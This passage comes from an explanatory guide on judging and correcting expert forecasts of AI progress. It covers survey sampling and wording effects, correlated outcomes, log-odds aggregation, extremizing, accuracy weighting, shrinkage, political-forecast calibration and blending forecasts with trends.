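The direction of error is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on how often change happens. Suppose the three groups in the political tournament gave the same average probabilities to a set of AI milestones, and 60% of the milestones were then reached.

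| Group | Average forecast | Error if 20% happen | Error if 60% happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 37% | 17 points too high | 23 points too low |
| Trained teams | 31% | 11 points too high | 29 points too low |
| Superforecasters | 21% | 1 point too high | 39 points too low |

The group with almost no lean in its political forecasts would have the largest lean in its AI forecasts. This is a simplification, since good forecasters try to estimate how often change happens in the field they are forecasting. But it fits the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to AI results that came true. A funder who took the political record as proof that expecting little change is a mark of skill would repeat the superforecasters' mistake.

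However, practised generalists can forecast well even when conditions change fast. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites evidence that Metaculus forecasters did better than infectious disease specialists on several questions about the pandemic. In an epidemic, anyone can look up last week's cases and how fast they are rising. AI benchmarks provide a similar trend, but there is none for the arrival of human-level AI or the chance of a catastrophe.

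At least in politics, forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term questions also tend to be well calibrated on long-term ones. The correlation among Tetlock's experts was 0.53. His long-term questions looked roughly five years ahead or a little more, so this supports trusting a forecaster with a good record on AI in 2026 when they forecast AI in 2031, but it gives little reason to trust their forecasts for 2060.

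## Check that a gap does not come from the sample or the wording

A survey's sample and wording can shift forecasts as much as a forecaster's background does. In 2023, the form of one question changed AI researchers' typical date for HLMI by 17 years, while the largest reported gap between background groups was 11 years. A funder who finds that one group expects AI later than another should first check who answered and how the question was worded.

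### Who did not answer

About a fifth of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2016 took their survey. The team compared respondents' public profiles with those of 399 randomly chosen people who had not replied.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 2,740 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |

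Respondents and non-respondents differ by a statistically significant amount in citations, experience and gender, but not in region. Grace and colleagues call the differences small, which seems right for the overall HLMI date. If everyone had answered, the average career would have been about two years longer. Seniority is only weakly linked to HLMI dates in their regression, so this would lengthen a 45-year wait by about one year, or by four years at the far end of the confidence interval.

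Prominent researchers were also less likely to respond in 2023. AI Impacts found that authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person it contacted. This means about 10% of them replied, compared with 15% of everyone contacted.

Having few senior respondents makes the estimate of their typical forecast less certain, but it doesn't create a gap by itself. A false gap appears when people's forecasts affect whether they reply, and the effect is stronger in one group than in the other. Suppose 1,000 junior and 1,000 senior researchers hold identical views, and half of each group expect HLMI before 2045. A fifth of the juniors reply, whatever their forecast. The seniors are busier and reply less often, at a rate of 15% among those who expect HLMI before 2045 and 5% among the rest. The survey then gets 100 early and 100 late forecasts from juniors, but 75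 early and 25 late ones from seniors. Seniors appear to expect HLMI much sooner, and giving their answers more weight to make up for their low numbers would not remove the error.

To avoid drawing replies mainly from researchers interested in the survey's subject, Grace and colleagues left the subject out of their 2016 invitation. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts first offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and no payment to another 1,003. Payment should attract people who wouldn't have answered out of interest alone, so a difference between the two groups' forecasts would suggest that interest was skewing the results. With perhaps 150 replies from each group, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

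The way organisers recruit people matters too. Karger and colleagues asked economists for the probability of their "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. Their median was 10%, while the median economist on the LEAP panel gave the same scenario 20%. People working on AI in industry or policy gave 15% in the first survey and 23% in the second. Within each survey, the two professions were therefore only three to five points apart. But a funder who compared the first survey's economists with the second survey's AI specialists would find a gap of 13 points, most of it due to the change of survey. (Some of the difference may reflect timing, since most of the first survey took place before the second.)

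### Asking for a year or a probability

In the surveys of AI researchers, half the respondents give years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities version) and the other half give probabilities for set years (the fixed-years version). Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" in the first version and "50%" in the second.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities version put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given the fixed-years version put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version produces more accurate dates, so the researchers combine the two sets of answers.

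Each respondent received one version at random, so comparisons within the survey are fair as long as both groups have a similar mix of versions. If 70% of one group and 30% of another had answered the fixed-years version, the groups would appear about seven years apart even if they agreed. Random assignment within a survey does not ensure a similar mix across surveys. A different mix does not explain the change in HLMI dates between 2022 and 2023, though, because even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37.

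### Every task or every job

A bigger difference appears when researchers are asked about jobs instead of tasks. In the 2023 survey, they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labour an even chance by 2116, 69 years later. Full automation sets the same standard as HLMI, but for every occupation instead of every task. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

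Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so differences in background are unlikely to explain the gap. The answers had also differed before, by 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had also just considered four specific jobs, including surgeon, and tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs first may have made full automation seem further off. The 2116 date for full automation also depends partly on the fitted curve, since fixed-years questions usually stop at 50 years and 2116 was 93 years away.

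Suppose a funder has a computer scientist's date of 2050 for HLMI and an economist's date of 2110 for the automation of all jobs. The difference in wording could account for the whole 60-year gap. Wording is less likely to explain the 2016 regional gap, or at least its direction, because North American-trained researchers gave later dates than Asian-trained ones for both targets, by 44 years for HLMI and 64 for full automation.

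Wording also affects forecasts of risk. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI systems, the median was 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to the form of the answer. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered with "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

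### Predicting what other panellists will say

LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

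Critics objected that a share of people is not a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20% = 37.5%, well above her own probability. This is her best answer if the scoring squares her error, as LEAP's did. If the scoring didn't square the error, her best answer would be 20%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster who took part later said he had misread the question.

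The critics also complained that the report had left out the words "best match", although a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true. They added that the slow scenario already included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, so people who expected less had no separate option. One of the report's authors replied that those people could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already been achieved.

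The institute asked experts to predict the panel's votes because it can count those votes and pay for accurate predictions, while people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. By early December 2025 it had corrected the report, which now describes 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

The correction can't show which question each person thought they were answering. Suppose experts and members of the public both believed the probability was 25%. If the experts followed the wording and the public gave their own probabilities, the two groups would appear 12.5 points apart.

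Later questions avoid the problem. Karger and colleagues asked people for their own probability of each scenario. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. In the example above, a majority would choose "rapid" only if rapid progress happened, so the panellist would give their true 25% if asked for the probability that a majority will choose "rapid", and the answer could still be scored.

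### Traits that come together

Even when the samples are sound and the questions identical, a gap between groups may come from a trait other than the one being compared. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, about 89% of the AI industry staff were under 45, against about 29% of the superforecasters, so any gap between those two groups could come from age rather than from working in the AI industry. Age can also vary with country or subfield, if a field has recently grown fastest in one country or around one method.

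Imagine 40 forecasters, split by age and employer:

| | AI company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 18 people | 2 people |
| Older | 2 people | 18 people |

If everyone at a company expects to wait 10 years for some milestone and everyone at a university expects to wait 20, regardless of age, then a younger group that is 90% company staff will average 11 years and an older group that is 90% university staff will average 19. The eight-year gap disappears when the funder compares younger and older people with the same kind of employer.

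Real answers are much noisier, and that comparison would depend on the four people who break the pattern. Age and employer correlate at 0.8 in this example, so measuring the effect of age with employer held fixed would take about 2.8 times as many people (1/(1 − 0.8²)) as if the two were unrelated.

A funder who only wants to predict errors doesn't always need to know which trait causes them. If the next group of forecasters has the same mix of ages and employers, the funder can use age in place of employer. But a correction for age will fail for a 60-year-old company executive, because it would treat the executive like a professor.

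### How many independent outcomes there are

A gap that passes these checks still doesn't show which group is wrong. That requires outcomes, and related outcomes repeat much of the same information. Suppose *n* forecast errors each have variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent outcomes:

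*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 4 questions | 38 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 38 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The four AI questions on which experts beat superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were all about closely related abilities. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the four questions count as only 4/3.4, or about 1.2, independent questions. The 0.8 is an assumption, since four outcomes are far too few to estimate it, but correlation makes a large difference. If the two groups were equally good, the experts would come closer on all four questions only one time in 16 if the questions were independent, compared with half the time on a single question.

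Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ. Twelve questions on AI benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, would count as only about 1.2 independent questions. Four questions each on mathematics, household robots and drug approvals would count as about 3.5 if errors had the same correlation within each subject but were unrelated across subjects.

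### A checklist for a group gap

- Compare the people who answered with those who didn't, and ask whether interest in AI could have affected who replied.
- Put the two groups' questions side by side. The event, the definition and the form of the answer should all match.
- Make sure each number is the forecaster's own probability or date, and not a guess about what other people will say.
- Compare people of the same age, country, employer and subfield, and count how many break the usual pattern.
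- Group the resolved questions by subject and calculate *m* using several plausible correlations. If it comes to one or two, the direction of error is still unknown.

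## Correct the combined forecast

A funder with forty forecasts of the same milestone needs one number to plan around. Aggregation combines many people's forecasts into one, and some methods also correct for the way people usually err.

Most of these methods work on log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20 and 90% has +2.20. Log-odds can take any value, so a correction can never produce an impossible probability such as 110%. Log-odds of *L* convert back to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−*L*).

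| Method | Combined log-odds | What the funder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Median or mean log-odds | middle or average value of *L* | the forecasts |
| Equal weight per group | average of the group averages | each forecaster's group |
| Weights from past accuracy | sum of *w* × *L*, with weights adding to 1 | a score for each person |
| Shift for one group | *L* + *c* × *d* for its members | the group's gap or error on many questions |
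| Shift for everyone | average *L* + *c* × *d* | outcomes, including events that didn't happen |
| Blend with a trend | (1 − *w*) × average *L* + *w* × *T* | a measured series and a test of past extrapolations |

Here *d* is the estimated gap or error, *c* is the share of it that the funder applies, and *T* is the forecast from the trend. The first two methods need no outcomes, while the reliability of the others is limited by the quality of the record of outcomes they use.

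### Combining forecasts without a track record

Suppose five people give a milestone probabilities of 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The median is 20% and the plain average is 24%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 17%. Random error tends to pull the plain average towards 50%. According to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, it doesn't pull the median that way or, arguably, the mean of the log-odds.

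The mean log-odds gives confident people more influence, which is a weakness when someone is wildly confident. If the person who said 2% had said 0.01%, the mean log-odds would give 7%, while the median would stay at 20%. A single answer of 0% would make the combined forecast 0% whatever the others thought. Estimates of the chance of human extinction do vary that widely, so the median is safer for them. The mean log-odds suits a handful of careful forecasters, because the median would discard most of what they know.

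Averaging log odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%. Anyone who combines forecasts of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress this way has to rescale the results.

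Combining date forecasts takes another step, because each person has a curve of probabilities over time. Zhang and colleagues described each respondent's curve by two numbers, its shape and its scale, and took the median of each separately. They had planned to average the curves year by year, as the 2016 survey did, but switched because evidence suggested that medians were more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. The median method gave a steeper curve, with less probability on very early and very late dates. In 2019, the two methods gave nearly the same 50% date for human-level machine intelligence, so the choice matters more to a funder planning around the 10% date.

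Giving each group equal weight stops the largest one from deciding the answer. If nine superforecasters say 10% and three domain experts say 25%, the median of all twelve is 10%, as if the experts hadn't replied. Averaging the twelve forecasts in log-odds gives 13%, and giving the two groups equal weight in that average gives 16%.

Weighting the groups equally makes sense when members of each group share evidence and blind spots. If errors correlate at 0.5 within each group and not at all between groups, the nine superforecasters should get only 1.2 times the weight of the three experts. If all twelve errors are independent, the superforecasters should get three times the weight, and equal weighting gives one eccentric expert far too much influence. The combined forecast also depends on how the funder draws the groups. Splitting the experts into economists and computer scientists would raise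 it from 16% to 19% even if no individual forecast changed, so the funder should choose the groups before looking at the forecasts.

### Pushing a forecast away from 50%

Many forecasting teams then extremize the combined probability, which means pushing it closer to 0% or 100%. The usual formula multiplies the log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 84% and one of 30% becomes 16%.

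*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows when a combined forecast should be corrected. In its example, a coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen one earlier toss land heads, so each gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads. The average of their forecasts is also two-thirds. That is correct if they saw the same toss, but if they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the probability should be three-quarters.

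A modest push has respectable support. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts from over 1,300 experts to develop a version with a single adjustable number. In the model studied in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), a small push is more likely to improve a forecast than to harm it. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, proved that averaging forecasts and then moving the result away from the prior, the probability before anyone saw evidence, guarantees better performance than is possible without knowing the prior.

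Extremizing assumes that the crowd's average is on the right side of 50% but too close to it. If everyone leans the same wrong way, extremizing makes the forecast more confidently wrong. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave four AI results an average probability of 24.6%, and all four happened. Doubling the log-odds of their forecasts lowers that average to 13.8% and worsens the Brier score from 0.58 to 0.76. Multiplying the log-odds by any factor above 1 would have worsened the score, because all four forecasts were below 50%.

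Even without a shared error, 50% is often the wrong point to push away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and forecasters give tomorrow an average of 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is likelier than usual, so their average should be pushed up. If *b* is the log-odds of the base rate and *a* is the factor, the log-odds of the extremized forecast are *b* + *a*(*L* − *b*). With a factor of 1.5, pushing away from 20% gives 36%, while pushing away from 50% gives 22%. Weather records give the base rate for rain, but there is no agreed base rate for AI milestones, so nobody can be sure which way to push a forecast of 30%.

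*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains the usual case for extremizing. Each expert has already allowed for the base rate, so averaging their forecasts gives it too much weight. But the paper shows that information the experts share weakens this case, and can even mean that the combined forecast should move back towards the base rate. People who forecast AI read the same papers and use the same models, so a funder should expect them to share much of their information. The paper tested its method on loan defaults and faulty used cars, with algorithms as the forecasters, so its accuracy may not carry over to AI forecasts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds that the analyst also has to choose the extremizing factor, which increases the risk of fitting past data too closely.

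A different method asks forecasters to predict what the others will answer. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) calculates the corrected forecast as 3*f* − 2*g*, where *f* is the average forecast and *g* is the average prediction of other people's forecasts. If people say 30% but expect others to say 25%, the result is 3 × 30 − 2 × 25 = 40%. Their private evidence has apparently raised their forecasts above what shared information alone would suggest, and a plain average gives that evidence too little weight. The method needs no track record, and the 2022 tournament collected predictions of other people's forecasts for its long-range questions. The method can't remove a mistake that everyone makes and expects others to make, because then *f* equals *g* and the correction is zero.

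### Weights from past accuracy

The funder can give more weight to people who have forecast better. In the method named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, giving a low, a middle and a high value for each. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time. On twenty questions, about one answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

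Suppose one expert's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, and another's are 4, 6, 6 and 4. The method calculates how likely a mismatch at least that large would be if the expert were well calibrated, which gives 0.83 for the first and 0.006 for the second. It weights each expert by this probability multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and drops anyone whose probability falls below a cut-off. The second expert would get almost no weight even with much narrower ranges.

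Contribution weights are based instead on how much each person improves the crowd's score. The analyst removes each person in turn, recalculates the crowd's average score and sees how much worse it gets. People whose removal improves the score get no weight. Someone with a mediocre record can earn a large weight by having been right when the rest were wrong.

Both methods choose between experts without adjusting anyone's forecast. If every expert's ranges are too low, Cooke's method picks the least bad expert and leaves that person's bias uncorrected.

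Weights based on a short record can also do worse than equal weights. If two forecasters have typical errors of 20 and 15 points, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weights are 23% and 77%, which reduce the typical error to 14.4 points. Equal weights give 15.2. If a run of luck leads the funder to swap the best weights, the error rises to 17.4. Compared with equal weights, the funder is risking 2.2 points to gain 0.8. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that weights that were ideal on past data often perform poorly on new data, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Weights are most useful when each person has answered dozens of varied questions, which few AI forecasters have.

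### Moving one group towards another

A funder who trusts experts more than superforecasters on AI might raise the superforecasters' probabilities, using the tournament's four AI questions to estimate how far. In log-odds, the superforecasters were below the experts by 0.98 on MATH, 1.46 on MMLU, 1.12 on QuALITY and 1.39 on the Mathematical Olympiad, an average of about 1.23. Adding the full average gap to the log-odds of a superforecaster's 10% forecast would raise the forecast to 28%.

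Four questions are too few to justify so large a change. Shrinkage reduces an estimated correction towards zero, and reduces it more when there is less evidence. A common version multiplies the correction by *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of independent questions and *k* is the number of questions at which the funder would apply half the correction. The value used here, *k* = 10, is an assumption.

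If the questions count as four, the multiplier is 4/14, or 0.29, and the shift is 0.29 × 1.23 = 0.35. Adding 0.35 to −2.20, the log-odds of a 10% forecast, raises the forecast to about 14%. If the questions are so closely related that they count as only 1.2, the multiplier is 1.2/11.2, or 0.11. The shift is then 0.13, and the forecast rises to about 11%.

| A superforecaster's 10% becomes | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 30 |
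|---|---|---|---|
| if the questions count as 4 | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| if they count as 1.2 | 15% | 11% | 10% |

The choice of *k* matters as much as the number of questions. In principle, *k* is the variance of the gap from one question to the next, divided by the variance of the true gaps between pairs of groups. The similarity of the tournament's four gaps is weak evidence for a small *k* and a large correction, because four questions about closely related abilities would produce similar gaps even if the next subject reversed them. Estimating *k* properly requires many pairs of groups and many subjects. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) faced a similar shortage of data in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, because their experts seldom updated their forecasts. They used a hierarchical model, which typically estimates each person's tendencies partly from everyone else's.

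Shrinking the correction also reduces the harm from guessing its direction wrong. When everything is in percentage points, a half-size correction gives three-quarters of the gain from a full one, and the funder needs to be only 62.5% sure of the direction instead of 75%.

These corrections move superforecasters towards the experts rather than towards the truth. On a question with a typical gap, adding 0.35 to the superforecasters' forecast and averaging the two groups equally is the same as giving the experts 64% of the weight with no correction. That would have helped on the four questions behind the estimate. By spring 2026 the gap had reversed on some questions, where the shift would have needed the opposite sign.

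### Moving everyone towards what happened

Removing the error that all groups share requires outcomes, and the wrong selection of outcomes can ruin the estimate. The four tournament events all happened, so raising the superforecasters' probabilities always improves their accuracy on these events. A log-odds shift of 3 lowers their Brier score from 0.82 to 0.19, a shift of 6 lowers it to 0.003, and larger shifts lower it further. The fitted correction is therefore infinite, and even a shift of 6 would turn a forecast of 1% into one of 80%.

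Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such a shift, makes the corrected probabilities add up to the number of events that happened. If four out of four forecast events happened, each corrected probability must be 100%.

Including events that didn't happen solves the problem. If forecasters gave 10% to each of ten milestones and three happened, the fitted shift is 1.35, which raises 10% to 30%. By February 2023, ten of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey had happened, against about nine expected. A shift fitted to all 32 would therefore have been close to zero, while one fitted only to the ten that happened would have been infinite.

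For a measure that is forecast every year, the funder can instead adjust the next forecast by part of the last error. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* tested this on economists' forecasts and recommends about half the error as a starting point. Carrying over half the errors in the 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed would raise the next forecast for Cybench by ten points, lower the one for SWE-bench Verified by about three and a half, and barely change the one for FrontierMath. A general upward shift learned from the 2022 tournament would have made the FrontierMath forecast worse, because it was already almost exactly right. However, carrying errors over works only while they persist, and a benchmark may be nearly solved before anyone has two or three years of errors to work from.

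### How Bright Line Watch corrects political scientists

A correction of this kind is in regular use in political forecasting. Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, asks several hundred political scientists for the probability of events such as a president defying the courts. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little and Bright Line Watch compared the experts' forecasts of 69 bad events with what happened. The average forecast was about 45%, and 22% of the events occurred.

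Field did predict the size of this error. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate, but they were still almost 20 points too high. If everyone else had matched their forecasts, most of the error would have remained.

Little took the median forecast for each event and fitted a smooth curve relating the medians to the outcomes. (Technically it is a generalized additive model with a cubic spline and a logit link, so the curve can bend where the data do but never leaves the range from 0 to 100%.) These values come from the curve as Bright Line Watch later applied it:

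| Median forecast | Adjusted forecast | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | −1.82 |
| 65% | 30% | −1.47 |
| 70% | 41% | −1.21 |
| 80% | 65% | −0.77 |

Shifting every forecast by the same amount would fit badly, because the experts were much better at the top of the scale than in the middle. Of the 16 events with medians above 75%, 13 happened, compared with one of the 40 with medians below 50%. That leaves only about thirteen events, with medians between 50% and 75%, for estimating the part of the curve where a few points make the most difference.

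On those 69 events, Little reports a Brier score of 0.20 for individual forecasts, 0.17 for the medians and 0.10 for the adjusted medians. Answering 22% every time would also have scored 0.17, so the medians were no better than the base rate until Little adjusted them. But he scored the curve on the same events he had used to fit it, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

There is less evidence from new events. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) found a correlation of 0.66 between the adjusted forecasts and those on Metaculus. In Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025), the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 9 points, and Metaculus gave the higher probability for six of ten events. Agreement with Metaculus is encouraging, but both sets of forecasts could be wrong.

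Some of those September 2025 forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports which events had happened by August 2026. The table covers the seven events for which Bright Line Watch gave adjusted forecasts in its text. Figures marked "about" were calculated by reversing the adjustment.

| Event by the end of 2026 | Median | Adjusted | By August 2026 |
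|---|---|---|---|
| Justice officials override normal procedures against a critic or opponent | about 70% | 41% | happened |
| Government seeks to revoke citizenship for conduct after naturalisation | about 75% | 53% | happened |
| Officials tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order | about 75% | 53% | no |
| Government alters or delays economic data | 80% | 65% | no |
| US citizen sent to a prison abroad | 70% | 41% | no |
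| President invokes the Insurrection Act | 65% | 30% | no |
| Suspension of habeas corpus | 50% | 14% | no |

If none of the last five events happens by 31 December, the adjustment will have improved the Brier score on all seven from 0.36 to 0.22. On the two events already settled, it worsened the score from 0.08 to 0.28. Because "yes" answers settle first, the settled events are a biased sample, and anyone who judged the adjustment on them alone in August would have dropped it. There are also only seven events, all involving one administration, and forecasters still disagree about whether past actions already satisfy some of the questions.

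Bright Line Watch still uses the method, fitting it to past medians and outcomes and showing the uncorrected medians beside the corrected ones. In 2026 it also asked experts what would follow if certain events occurred, such as whether a prosecution would end in conviction. It suspected that these forecasts were too pessimistic as well, but didn't correct them because it had no earlier forecasts of that type to fit the method to. Forecasts of AI catastrophe also lack a track record from which to estimate a correction, so past excess alarm about American politics doesn't justify lowering them.

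### Blending with a trend

Where AI progress has been measured over time, the funder can combine the crowd's forecast with an extrapolation of the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median forecasts in its 2022 tournament beat trend extrapolation, so the trend should get substantial weight. *Combining forecasts*, a set of course notes, recommends averaging whenever there are several ways to approach a question, and equal weights are a sensible default.

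Another reason to include the trend is that people tend to assume trends will fade, according to *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter on business forecasting. That assumption can help with distant forecasts, since many trends do weaken, but it can make short-range forecasts too cautious. So the trend should get more weight in forecasting next year's benchmark score than in forecasting a date in the 2040s.

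Unlike a uniform shift, a blend can move forecasts in different directions. It raises them where measured progress has been fast but the crowd expects a slowdown, and lowers them where a technology has barely advanced but the crowd expects a breakthrough. This is useful when the same forecasters underestimate progress in AI and overestimate it in carbon capture.

For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue, the average should be geometric. For AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025, the median forecast was $16 billion and the extrapolation was $19 billion, which gives a geometric average of $17.4 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, so the average would have improved on the median forecast only slightly.

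Trends in scores with a ceiling need to be extended in log-odds. If a model's score rises from 50% to 80% in a year, extending a straight line gives an impossible 110% the next year, while extending the same change in log-odds gives 94%. Human-level AI has no trend to blend into the forecast, and choosing a stand-in, such as spending on computing power, only replaces one judgement with another.

### When to keep a correction and when to drop it

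A correction has to improve forecasts on questions that were not used to fit it. The funder should write down the formula, the groups, the subjects it covers and the score before seeing the test outcomes. Otherwise the funder could easily try several values of *k* and keep whichever happened to work.

The test questions should come from a later period or a different subject than the questions used to fit the correction. A random split can put closely related questions in both sets, and the test then mostly repeats the fit. The funder should also set a scoring date in advance and count every milestone not reached by its deadline as a failure. The corrected forecast has to beat the uncorrected median and, where there is a trend, a simple extrapolation of it.

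The funder should compare scores by subject, because a large gain in one subject can raise the average even when others get worse. Suppose a correction improves the Brier score by 0.06 for mathematics, 0.04 for coding and 0.03 for revenue, but worsens it by 0.05 for robots and 0.01 for games. The average gain is 0.014, with a standard error of about 0.020, so the funder would have no good reason to apply the correction to every subject. A correction for mathematics alone might be worth having, but it would need a fresh test because the idea came from these results.

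Passing such a test takes more data than most funders will have. If the crowd's probabilities are ten points too low on average, a perfect correction improves the Brier score by only 0.01. Individual outcomes vary so much that the gain would reach two standard errors only after about 300 independent questions. If the probabilities are 25 points too low, about 50 questions would be enough. Until the correction passes, the funder can plan around the uncorrected median and calculate the corrected forecast alongside it to build a record without risk.

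The rule for dropping a correction should be equally definite. The funder could go back to the median when the correction's total gain over the latest 20 test questions falls below zero. With so few questions, this rule will sometimes discard a good correction through bad luck, but that does little harm if the funder keeps scoring the correction and can bring it back. A correction should also return to testing whenever its forecasters learn how they have been erring, because they may start to correct for the error themselves.
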